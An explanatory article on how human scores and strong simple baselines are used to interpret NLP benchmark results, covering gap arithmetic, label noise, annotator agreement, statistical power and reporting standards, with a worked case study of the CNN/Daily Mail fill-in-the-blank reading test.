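# Human baselines and strong baselines in judging progress on language tasks

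## Why a score needs a human score and a strong simple system beside it

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read, write and translate human language. Researchers measure progress in the field mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with scoring rules, used to compare systems. A typical item is a short passage with a question about it, and a typical score is the percentage of items a system gets right. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 84% can be strong on one benchmark and weak on another, depending on how well people and a simple, well-built system do on the same items.

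An invented benchmark has 1,000 items, each pairing a passage with a yes-or-no question, and half of the right answers are "yes". Tossing a coin scores about 50%. A simple word-counting system scores 75%, and a group of people scores 90%. A research team then announces a new model that scores 84%.

### The example in numbers

A baseline is a score that researchers compare with a new system's score, and there are three here. The 50 is the trivial baseline, the score from guessing or from always giving the most common answer. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) puts the sensible floor for accuracy on a balanced two-way test at 50%, since a random guesser reaches that, although accuracy can in principle fall to 0%. The 75 is a strong baseline if someone built and tuned the simple system with care. The 90 is the human baseline, the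 score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full points for a human score only if the benchmark's makers explain how they obtained it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) asks that people work with the same instructions, response format and tools as the systems.

A common way to combine these numbers is the share of the gap closed:

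share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) / (human − baseline)

The new model has closed 85% of the gap between guessing and the human score, (84 − 50) / (90 − 50), but only 60% of the gap between the simple system and the human score, (84 − 75) / (90 − 75). If the 90 came from people in a hurry, and careful people score 95, the second share falls to 9/20, or 45%, even though the model hasn't changed.

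| Starting point | People score 90 | People score 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (50) | 85% | 76% |
| Simple system (75) | 60% | 45% |

Well-known charts use this arithmetic. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform for collecting test items that current models get wrong, plotted the history of popular benchmarks with initial performance at −1 and human performance at 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* does the same for a general audience, with the starting point at −100. A line on such a chart can climb steeply because the first system was poor. On the Our World in Data scale, the invented model is at −15 if the first system was a guesser and at −40 if it was the word counter.

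A gold label is the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. Gold labels often come from crowdworkers, people whom researchers hire through an online platform to do small paid tasks. Some labels are wrong or arbitrary, which is called label noise. Label noise can be considerable. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that new human judgments often disagreed with the published labels on a set of common benchmarks that had a single "correct" answer per item.

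If 30 of the 1,000 labels in the example are wrong, a reader who answers every question correctly scores 97. This score is the ceiling, and it can differ from the human baseline, as it does here. A system could pass 97 only by matching some of the wrong labels. Headroom is the distance between the best system's score and either the human baseline or the ceiling. The new model therefore has 6 points of headroom to the hurried people's score, 11 to the careful people's score and 13 to the ceiling.

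Researchers look for label noise partly by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who label the same items independently give the same answer. Two people who are each right on 90% of two-choice items, and who make errors independently, agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two people guessing at random would agree on 50%, so researchers usually correct for chance, which gives (82 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.64. Statistics of this kind are called kappa, and they subtract the trivial baseline as the gap formula does.

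Human scores can change for reasons that have little to do with how well people read. A score based on only a hundred items has several points of sampling error, and a majority vote (the answer most annotators gave, scored as if it came from one person) often beats the typical individual. Both matter for claims of human parity, which say that a system's output is as good as people's. Such claims usually rest on finding no significant difference between the two, which is more likely with a small sample.

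Another comparison checks whether the test requires reading the passages. A system answers the questions with the passages hidden, and its score is called a partial-input baseline because the system gets only part of the input. If that score reaches 70, many of the questions can be answered without the passage.

### What a human score establishes

Before asking how well a system does a task, one has to know whether the task is feasible, meaning that its inputs and labels allow someone or something to answer well above the trivial baseline. Human success is the most direct evidence of this. Suppose people score 90 on the invented test. Over 1,000 items, luck cannot explain that score, so the passage and the question, together with what the readers already know, must contain enough information to settle most answers. The gold labels must also follow a consistent rule, because nobody can reliably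 match random labels. And the instructions must make sense to someone who did not write them.

A human score is useful when a system does badly. Suppose the best system scores 55. Without a human score, researchers can't tell whether the problem is hard or the test is broken, and they might spend a year trying to fix errors that come from wrong labels. If people score 90 on the same test, the fault lies with the system. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

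A task may still be feasible even if people fail at it, and a study of fake hotel reviews is an example. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 five-star reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid crowdworkers a dollar apiece to write 400 fake ones for the same hotels. The gold labels therefore came from how each review was made, not from readers' judgments.

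Three student volunteers then judged 160 of the reviews. They scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and only the first was clearly better than chance. Their majority vote reached 58.1%, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.11. A simple classifier that used how often each part of speech occurred (nouns, verbs, pronouns and so on) scored 73.0%, and the best classifier scored 89.8%, so the task was more feasible than the human scores alone might have suggested. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) gives human accuracy as 57% on these positive reviews and 61% on a later set of negative ones, again below the classifiers.

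The comparison is not quite even. The classifiers learned from hundreds of labelled reviews and were scored on all 800, while the students had no training and judged only some of them. The genuine reviews focused on bathrooms and location and the fake ones on husbands and vacations, so the classifiers may partly have detected whether the writer had ever seen the room. Still, the students' failure does not show that the task was impossible, because the text contained information they did not use. The gap formula does not work here either, since it needs a human score well above the floor. With people at 58.1, the best classifier has closed about 490% of the gap, which has no useful meaning.

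A human score is not an upper limit either. People tire, misread and skip instructions, and machines do better at some tasks, such as guessing the next word of a running text. A system can also outscore people without doing the task better. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that systems can find spurious correlations between the training items and the test items, and so give the expected answer without clear evidence for it. A human reader has no access to those correlations, so where the labels are wrong or doubtful, a system can gain points that a careful person would lose.

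A score above the human baseline shows that the system matched more gold labels on the test items than the people tested did. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) object to looser uses of "human-level" for this reason in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. Their example is the claim of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification. The classifier sorted images much like those in its training data, while a dermatologist has to handle whatever cases patients bring in.

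### What a strong baseline establishes

The human score concerns the task, while the simple system helps show where a gain came from. The invented model beats guessing by 34 points, and its makers would like to credit their new method. But a new system usually comes with other changes too, such as more training data or several weeks of tuning. The word counter scores 25 points above guessing without the new method, which leaves 9 points for the method to explain. Even that figure is reliable only if the word counter had the same data and was tuned as carefully. If another week of tuning raises the word counter's score to 82, the gap shrinks to 2 points.

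In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three comparisons that a new method needs. The first is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component and check whether the score drops. The second is with a simpler kind of model, to see whether it does as well, and the third is with the best existing systems of similar complexity. Passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary, because a much simpler system can score just as well as a complicated one even when every part of the complicated system contributes to its score.

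Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in leading science journals, each built around a new deep learning method, and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a reasonable baseline for each task. The baselines could not use a pretrained model and had at most half an hour to run. The researchers scored them with the gap formula, using the published method's result in place of the human score. The median baseline recovered 95.5% of the distance from a trivial predictor to the published result, and on 12 of the 36 tasks, a baseline that the model wrote in one attempt matched or beat that result. These are science tasks rather than language tasks, and some of the baselines were arguably not simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library.

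Sometimes the right strong baseline is the model the researchers started from. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-ran small models that other groups had trained further, by reinforcement learning, to solve mathematics problems. One popular test had only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raised the score by 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed made scores on the small tests vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. When every model ran in the same set-up, the improvements over the shared starting model fell entirely within that model's own range of variation. Improvements from training on worked examples held up better.

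*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how such errors usually arise. A team measures its own model carefully, then compares the result with a number from a leaderboard or someone else's paper, where the conditions were different. Running both systems through the same evaluation avoids the problem.

Weak baselines persist because few people gain by improving them. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) contrasts two benchmarks for recommending films. On one, published baselines stayed misleadingly low for years because researchers got little credit for good results with a well-known method and found them hard to publish. The other was the Netflix Prize, a contest with a public leaderboard. Tuning old methods was the surest way to move up that leaderboard, and the contest's baselines were sound.

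Relying on results from out-of-date systems can also make the field look further behind than it is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) discusses an influential paper on the failures of reading systems. The best systems in that paper made more than twice as many errors as the state of the art by 2021.

### From a higher score to progress

Suppose the invented benchmark passes all these checks: people score 95, the simple system is a strong one and the new model really is 9 points better. That would not be enough to show progress in understanding language. In *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), the computational linguist David Schlangen argues that progress on a task is worth only as much as the task, and sets out what else would have to be true.

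*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) summarises the reasoning that links a dataset to language competence. The dataset, here the 1,000 items, is supposed to exemplify a task, such as answering questions about a passage. The task is supposed to require certain capabilities, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Competent speakers have those capabilities, so a model that acquires them is a step towards a model of language competence. The score measures only performance on the dataset, so any conclusion about the task, the capabilities or language competence is an inference, which papers mostly leave unstated.

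Linking a dataset to a task requires two checks. Verifying the dataset means confirming that its labels are correct. Validating it, which is harder, means arguing that its items represent the task. Schlangen gives the example of a collection of giraffe photographs that all have accurate captions but represent giraffe description rather than image description in general. A partial-input baseline can also reveal this problem. If a system does well without information that the task is supposed to require, the dataset is a poor example of the task.

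The link from task to capability is weaker still. A claim that a task requires some capability is useful only if it names the capability precisely enough to be wrong, since "this task requires the ability to do this task" is always true. People may need the capability to do the task only because they cannot pick up the statistical patterns that a machine can exploit. A system could therefore match a human baseline of 95 without using the capability, and we cannot tell from the baseline how the system reached its score.

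The 9-point gain supports only a modest conclusion. If the new model differs from the old one by a single design change, Schlangen takes the higher score as a sign that the change may be responsible. Confidence should grow if the trained model also does well on a second dataset that poses the same task differently.

When Schlangen was writing, researchers trained a separate model on each benchmark, so a score showed what a method could learn from that dataset. Current models take on new tasks from a written instruction, a change Schlangen discusses in *LLMs as Function Approximators* (2024). This change makes the last link more important, because people now read scores as evidence of general abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested that interpretation with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). If reasoning and knowledge tests measure different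 things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. One explanation is that stronger models are better at everything. In that case the rankings reflect real differences between models, but a benchmark's label is poor evidence of which ability it measures.

Schlangen's group now tests models by having them play word games with each other, and it still reports a human score. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) report that people averaged 86.9 out of 100 on an initial set of games, against 82.2 for the best model on their leaderboard at the time. Human scores varied widely between games. People scored 100 on a game of picking out the object that a partner describes, but 72 on the word puzzle Wordle, where a model could beat them comfortably and still have much room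 to improve.

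## How a human score is collected and compared with a machine's

In the invented benchmark, replacing hurried readers with careful ones cut the share of the gap that the new model closed from 60% to 45%. Researchers make choices with effects this large at every step, from recruiting the readers to writing up the human score.

### Recruiting, instructing and paying people

Ordinary variation between people is already large. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of marking short noun phrases in sentences, seven annotators worked through the same 100 sentences, and the researchers scored each of them as if they were a competing system. They used the F-measure, which combines the share of a person's marked phrases that were correct with the share of all correct phrases that the person found. The best annotator scored 92.92 and the weakest 83.86. If a team had hired only the two weakest, it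 would have reported a human score of 85, and a system scoring 89 would have appeared to beat people. The same system would have fallen short if the team had hired the two strongest, because the human score would have been 92.7.

Hiring people who lack the background a test assumes lowers the human score, and hiring specialists raises it. Testing the benchmark's own makers also raises it, and "expert" scores typically come from them, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019). They know the labelling rules and the tricks a question can contain, so they score closer to the ceiling than outsiders would. If they also wrote the gold labels, they tend to repeat their own mistakes and get credit for them, which can inflate the score.

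Instructions matter because a system trained on a benchmark sees thousands of labelled examples, while a person may get one paragraph. Some labelling conventions are close to arbitrary, such as whether "some of the guests left" implies that some stayed. A person who understands the passage can still lose the point by guessing the convention wrongly. Practice items with the answers shown afterwards reduce such losses and raise the human score. The crowdworkers who set the human standard for GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks, practised this way. The practice items have to come from outside the test, or the score will be too high. A trial run with a few people also helps to catch confusing wording, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, lists one among the steps to take before the main test. Some researchers also dismiss anyone who does badly on the practice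 items, which raises the score further but means that it describes only the people who passed.

A flat fee per item rewards people for working quickly, which tends to lower their score, while a bonus for right answers rewards care. Tight time limits also lower the score. Letting people use a web browser raises it, which gives them an advantage in the comparison if the system has no browser.

### Choosing the items

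Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually give them a random subset of the benchmark. A different subset would have produced a slightly different score. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains. For a score p on n items, the interval extends on each side by

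1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If people score 90% on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 5.9 points, so the confidence interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. On 500 items, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. The error is modest here. For 90 right answers out of 100, an alternative formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 82.6 to 94.5, which is slightly lower at both ends than the first formula's range.

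Neither interval is wide enough if the items come in groups. A reader who misunderstands a passage may miss all ten questions about it, so 500 questions on 50 passages provide less information than 500 questions on separate passages. The intervals also don't account for chance in which people took part. Testing the same five readers on more items gives a more precise estimate for those five, but little information about how five others would have done.

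Testing people on a selective sample of items biases the human score, whereas a small random sample only makes it noisier. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* points out that many benchmarks leave out items on which annotators disagree. If people answer only the remaining items and the system also answers the disputed ones, the human score will be too high by comparison.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

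### How many items it takes to detect a difference

Suppose people really would score 90 on an endless supply of items and a model 88. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that exists, and researchers conventionally want at least 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items needed when both sides answer the same ones:

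N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

Here δ is the true difference, 0.02, and σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference. That difference is 1 when only the people are right, −1 when only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. If only the people are right on 6% of the items and only the model on 4%, the study needs about 1,950 items. If the two sides make their errors independently, they disagree more often and the study needs about 3,840. Using the same items for both sides therefore helps most when people and machines tend to get the same items wrong, which may not be the case.

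With 100 items, the same study would detect the two-point difference only about 9% of the time. It would probably report no significant difference, and a reader might take that for human parity. A gap has to be about 6.2 points to be significant on 100 items, so any study that did find a significant gap would exaggerate the true one at least threefold.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) checked how common this problem was in language research. For each GLUE test, they estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that the test could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that had claimed a new record.

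| Test | Items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

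On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. Across the tests, Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. They predicted this from other published results because most of the papers had not reported a significance test.

Studies in which people rated systems' output were smaller still. Card and colleagues collected 117 such comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. Under typical conditions, the most common design, three raters and 100 items, had too little statistical power to detect a difference between two systems unless it was at least a fifth of the rating scale.

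Later benchmarks are often larger, but the leading models' scores are also closer together. Kotawala looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models fell short of the 80% standard, or six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined nine models on MMLU, an earlier test of the same kind, and found that three of the eight gaps were not statistically significant. Researchers can avoid this problem in a new study by calculating beforehand how many items they need, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) supplies formulas for doing so. On a very large test, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, as a tenth of a point did on QQP.

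### Combining several people's answers

Suppose five annotators answer two-choice questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

The majority vote of five fairly careless people is right 94.2% of the time, a score that could be mistaken for careful work. The vote is more accurate than one person because, when one person makes a mistake, at least three of the other four are right 82% of the time and outvote it.

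Majority voting raises the human score less when annotators make the same errors. Suppose that everyone answers the same 10% of the questions wrong, and that each annotator independently has an 88.9% chance of being right on each of the others. Each annotator then scores 80% overall on average. A majority vote of five is right on 98.8% of the other questions, for an overall score of 89.0%. Adding more annotators can't raise that score above 90%. If all the errors are shared, the vote scores 80%, the same as one person.

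Real annotators share errors because they share a language, reading habits and the same unclear instructions. The three students who judged hotel reviews averaged 57.3%, and their majority vote reached only 58.1%. A majority vote can also hide systematic disagreement. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* gives the example of The Dress, a photograph in which some people saw a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one. Each person was sure of what they saw. A majority vote would record only one label, so an eleven-to-ten split would look the same as a unanimous choice.

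Voting usually raises the human score. Comparing five people's vote with a model's single answer therefore favors the people, because the model could also answer five times and vote.

### Which human score to report

Benchmark makers have used several different figures under the name of human performance. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* lists an average over judges for the Children's Book Test, a majority vote for SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next, and agreement between annotators for ROCStories, a test of choosing a story's ending. The makers of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, also derived their figure from agreement. These numbers are not interchangeable. The five annotators who are each right 80% of the time can produce any of the following:

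| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 80 | How well does a typical member of this group do? |
| Best person | about 85 on 100 items | How well can a skilled individual do? |
| Majority vote | 94.2 | How often does the group's shared answer match the gold label? |
| Agreement between two people | 68 | How consistently do people apply the instructions? |

A model scoring 82 would be above the average person, below the vote and far above the agreement rate. The average suits a claim that a system does as well as a typical reader, while the vote is better for showing how much systems can still improve, since it is usually closer to the highest achievable score.

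The best person's score can be misleading. All five annotators in the example are equally good, and the 85 is luck, because somebody will usually come out several points ahead on a set of 100 items. To find a person who really is better, researchers can pick the winner on one set of items and report that person's score on another.

The agreement rate is the easiest to misread, because it doesn't measure whether answers are right. Suppose two people answer questions with two choices, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will both be right on about 64% of the questions and both wrong on about 4%, so they will agree on about 68%, which is well below either person's accuracy. But two people who misunderstand the instructions in the same way can agree on every question while getting them all wrong.

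Correcting for chance solves a different problem, which is that people can agree often just by favoring the same label. Suppose 90% of the right answers are "no", and two people each say "no" at random nine times out of ten without reading the items. They agree on 82% of the items, as often as the two 90%-accurate readers in the earlier example, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 rather than 0.64. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that kappa subtracts the agreement expected from how often each person uses each label. Kappa cannot detect a shared misunderstanding, and it can be a perfect 1 even when both people make the same mistakes. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) points out that the same level of agreement can also have different consequences, because annotators may disagree on the items that matter most to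 the final score or on those that matter least.

A machine's agreement with the majority of human raters is not comparable to the agreement between two individual raters, because a majority is steadier and easier to match. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, and pairs of them gave exactly the same rating 57.6% of the time on average. An automatic judge matched the majority of the four on 67.9% of the images, but that ten-point gap does not show that the judge was better than a person. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, while pairs of people averaged 0.531. By that measure the judge was about as good as a fifth annotator, which is also the study's conclusion.

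People sometimes treat agreement as a limit on what a machine can achieve. *Rule Writing or Annotation* took each annotator's score against the gold standard as an effective upper bound for a system trained on that person's labels, and its systems came close to those scores. James, drawing on earlier work, advises against treating agreement as a hard limit. The voting arithmetic supports that advice, because a system trained on many people's labels can average out their errors if those errors are scattered, much as a vote does, and become more accurate than any of the people who labeled the data.

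### When the gold labels are wrong

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, even a person who answers every question correctly scores only 95%. The effect on a comparison between human and machine scores depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose 5% of the labels on a two-choice test are wrong, and the errors are scattered at random. A person who answers 90% of the questions correctly matches 90% of the correct labels and, by answering wrongly, 10% of the wrong ones. Their measured score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. A perfect reader would score 95%, so the measured gap between the two is 9 points, while the true gap is 10. Random label noise lowers good scores and brings them closer together, but it changes their order only by chance.

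Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a system can learn the pattern if the same people labelled its training items. For example, the annotators may have marked nearly every sentence containing "not" as negative, including "not bad at all". Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong labels. A perfect reader answers all 1,000 correctly but scores 95%. A system that matches 940 of the 950 good labels and 30 of the 50 bad ones scores 97%, although it has answered only 960 questions correctly (the 940, plus the 20 whose bad labels it failed to match). The benchmark therefore ranks the two in the wrong order. People who haven't seen the training labels are in the reader's position, and the better they read, the more points they lose on the bad labels.

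Asking new people is one way to find doubtful labels. Lance Ying and colleagues did this in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* for ten benchmark tasks, including spotting irony, judging whether an act was morally permissible and working out what a character in a story believed. They drew 30 items at random from each task and recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online platform. Each person rated 30 items on a slider from 1 to 100.

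On average, 63.5% of the participants agreed with the benchmark's label for an item. On 26.7% of the 300 items, fewer than half agreed. One item asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. Most participants found it more supportive than not, but the label was "unsupportive".

A revised version of the paper gives different figures. It covers nine tasks, leaving out one about film dialogue, and uses 2,685 answers from 117 people paid $15 an hour. On average across the tasks, people matched the label 69.7% of the time. They scored 88% on simple ethical questions, 73% on irony and 45% on supportive remarks. The 45% is somewhat better than guessing, because that task has three possible answers and chance is therefore 33% by the paper's own rule, but the paper lists chance as 50% and describes the score as below chance. Some of the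 other figures rest on little data, such as the ambiguous-story task, which has 120 answers, or four per item.

Low agreement with a label can mean that the label is wrong, that the item is ambiguous or that people weren't paying attention. The revised study asked participants how confident they were, which helps to separate these explanations. On some of the irony and fantasy items, people clustered at both ends of the slider and were confident, which looks more like two ways of reading the item than like carelessness. A single gold label marks one of those groups wrong. A model that scored 95 on the irony items would therefore be better than these participants at predicting the labels, but this would be only weak evidence that it was better at recognising irony.

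### Reporting the result

Readers can allow for these choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for model reports, the documents in which AI developers publish test results for a new model. The standard was written for one family of safety tests, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any benchmark.

At a minimum, a developer must state how many people took the test and what qualified them, give their scores, and describe the time and resources they had. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question and how uncertain their score is. It must disclose any important differences between the people's test and the model's, such as letting people answer only questions in their own field. The model report must include all of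 this, even if another organisation collected the baseline.

In one of the standard's invented sample entries, 15 experts have up to eight hours and earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, and may not use AI assistants. They average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7 to 72.3, so even a well-funded baseline can be uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer some other comparison. Acceptable reasons include prohibitive cost, legal obstacles and evidence that earlier models already far outscored experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models is risky, because those models keep improving too, which can make it hard to see how high absolute performance has become. They also warn that a baseline from people with too little time, help or incentive will be artificially low. Such a baseline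 overstates the danger in a safety test and makes the system look further ahead than it is in a test of progress.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were not met by any. All three developers had used some version of the same test. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports included human scores for it but no labelled confidence intervals, while the Google DeepMind report included the intervals but no human scores.

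Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which readers could not have learned from the original chart. The researchers note that one comparison was uneven because the experts had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. This difference in format can change scores substantially. Two OpenAI models both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer, but 44% and 35% when they had to find all the correct ones.

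The three reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so they probably make the industry's general practice look better than it was. They also appeared before the standard did, so the developers had not been trying to meet it. All three assessors had helped write the standard, although they sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

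## Fill-in-the-blank reading tests: CNN/Daily Mail and LAMBADA

In a fill-in-the-blank test, the reader supplies a word removed from a text. Such tests are easy to make in bulk because the missing word is the correct answer and nobody has to write questions. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made two that were large enough to train neural networks. They published no human score and compared their own systems with unnecessarily weak baselines. Another team showed the following year how much this mattered.

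### Questions made from news summaries

CNN and the Daily Mail publish bullet points with their online articles, and each bullet point paraphrases something in the article. Hermann and colleagues collected 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, then made questions by blanking out one name at a time in the bullet points, with the removed name as the correct answer. This produced more than a million questions.

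Many of these questions could have been answered without the article. For example, a reader could complete a headline about a bra that helps women beat breast ____ from general knowledge. To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues used a program to identify expressions that refer to the same person, place or thing, and replaced each name with a numbered marker. They reshuffled the numbers every time a system saw the item. In one question, a producer will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, a television presenter. Clarkson becomes "ent212" and the right answer becomes "ent193", so knowing about Clarkson doesn't help. They concluded that performance on their questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

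They then tested several systems. The simplest ignored the question and chose the name that occurs most often in the article. A slightly better one also ruled out names already in the question. The frame-semantic system used a parser to extract who did what to whom in the question, then looked for the same relation in the article. The word-distance system lined up the blank with each mention of a name in the article and measured how close the question's other words were to their matches in the surrounding text.

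The other three were neural networks. The Deep LSTM Reader processed the question and the article as a single long sequence, one word at a time. The Attentive Reader weighted each word of the article based on its relevance to the question, and the Impatient Reader recalculated those weights after every word of the question.

| System | CNN (%) | Daily Mail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent name | 33.2 | 25.5 |
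| Most frequent name not in the question | 39.3 | 32.8 |
| Frame-semantic | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Word distance | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Deep LSTM Reader | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8 | 68.0 |

On CNN, the best neural reader scored 12.9 points higher than the best simple system. Hermann and colleagues also tested a version of the Attentive Reader that gave every word the same weight. It scored only 39.4%, so the weighting mattered within that design, though a much simpler kind of system might still have done as well as the full Attentive Reader.

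### A stronger classifier and a better-built reader

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, suspected that the simple systems were not very strong. The frame-semantic system had done worse than plain word distance, and they thought its parser missed too much to represent what conventional methods could do. They built a classifier that ranks the names in an article using eight kinds of feature:

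- whether the name occurs in the article
- whether it occurs in the question
- how often it occurs in the article
- where in the article it first occurs
- whether the one or two words on either side of the blank also appear next to the name in the article
- how close the question's other words are to the name, on average
- whether the name shares a sentence with another name or a verb from the question
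- whether the name and the blank have the same grammatical relation to the same word

The classifier scored 67.9% on CNN, 4.1 points above the best neural reader in the original paper and 17 points above word distance. On the Daily Mail it scored 68.3%, just below the Attentive Reader's 69.0%. Chen and colleagues also removed one feature at a time and measured accuracy on CNN's development questions, a separate set used while building a system. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 60.5% without the matching of neighbouring words and to 63.7% without the frequency count, though neither feature requires much understanding of the article.

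They then rebuilt the Attentive Reader, mostly by simplifying it. Their version weighted the article's words with a different formula, had one fewer layer, and chose only among names in the article instead of the whole vocabulary. It scored 72.7% on CNN, almost 10 points more than the original, and 73.6% after they renumbered the markers in order of appearance. They thought the new weighting formula was the only important design change.

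Both the neural and the simple systems in the original comparison had therefore scored lower than they could have. The original neural readers beat the simple methods by 12.9 points but did no better than the new classifier. When both systems were carefully built, the neural one led by 5.7 points (73.6 − 67.9), which is less than half the original gap but still a real advantage.

### The hand check of 100 questions

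Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from the CNN development set and sorted them by what a reader would need to answer them.

| What the question needs | Questions | Classifier right | Neural reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Following a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
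| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not answerable: error in marking the names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Only 2 of the 100 questions needed more than one sentence, although Hermann and colleagues had believed that most did. The neural reader's advantage came almost entirely on questions involving paraphrases and partial clues. It was better at recognising the same statement in different words, which is useful but much less than following an article.

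Chen and colleagues judged 25 of the questions unanswerable or too ambiguous for a person to answer with confidence. Hermann and colleagues' appendix contains examples of both problems. In one article, the program had given "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers, so the Attentive Reader's answer was scored as wrong even though it referred to the right woman. In a question about where a car bomb had exploded, the gold label was the city, but the system named the province that the city was in.

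If a quarter of the questions have no answer a reader could find, the maximum score is about 75%, plus any lucky guesses. The two systems got 4 and 6 of the 25 bad questions right, so a perfect reader with similar luck would score about 80%. The neural system answered 70 of the 75 sound questions correctly. Its score of 73.6% leaves about 26 points of room for improvement if the maximum is 100%, but only about 6 if it is 80%.

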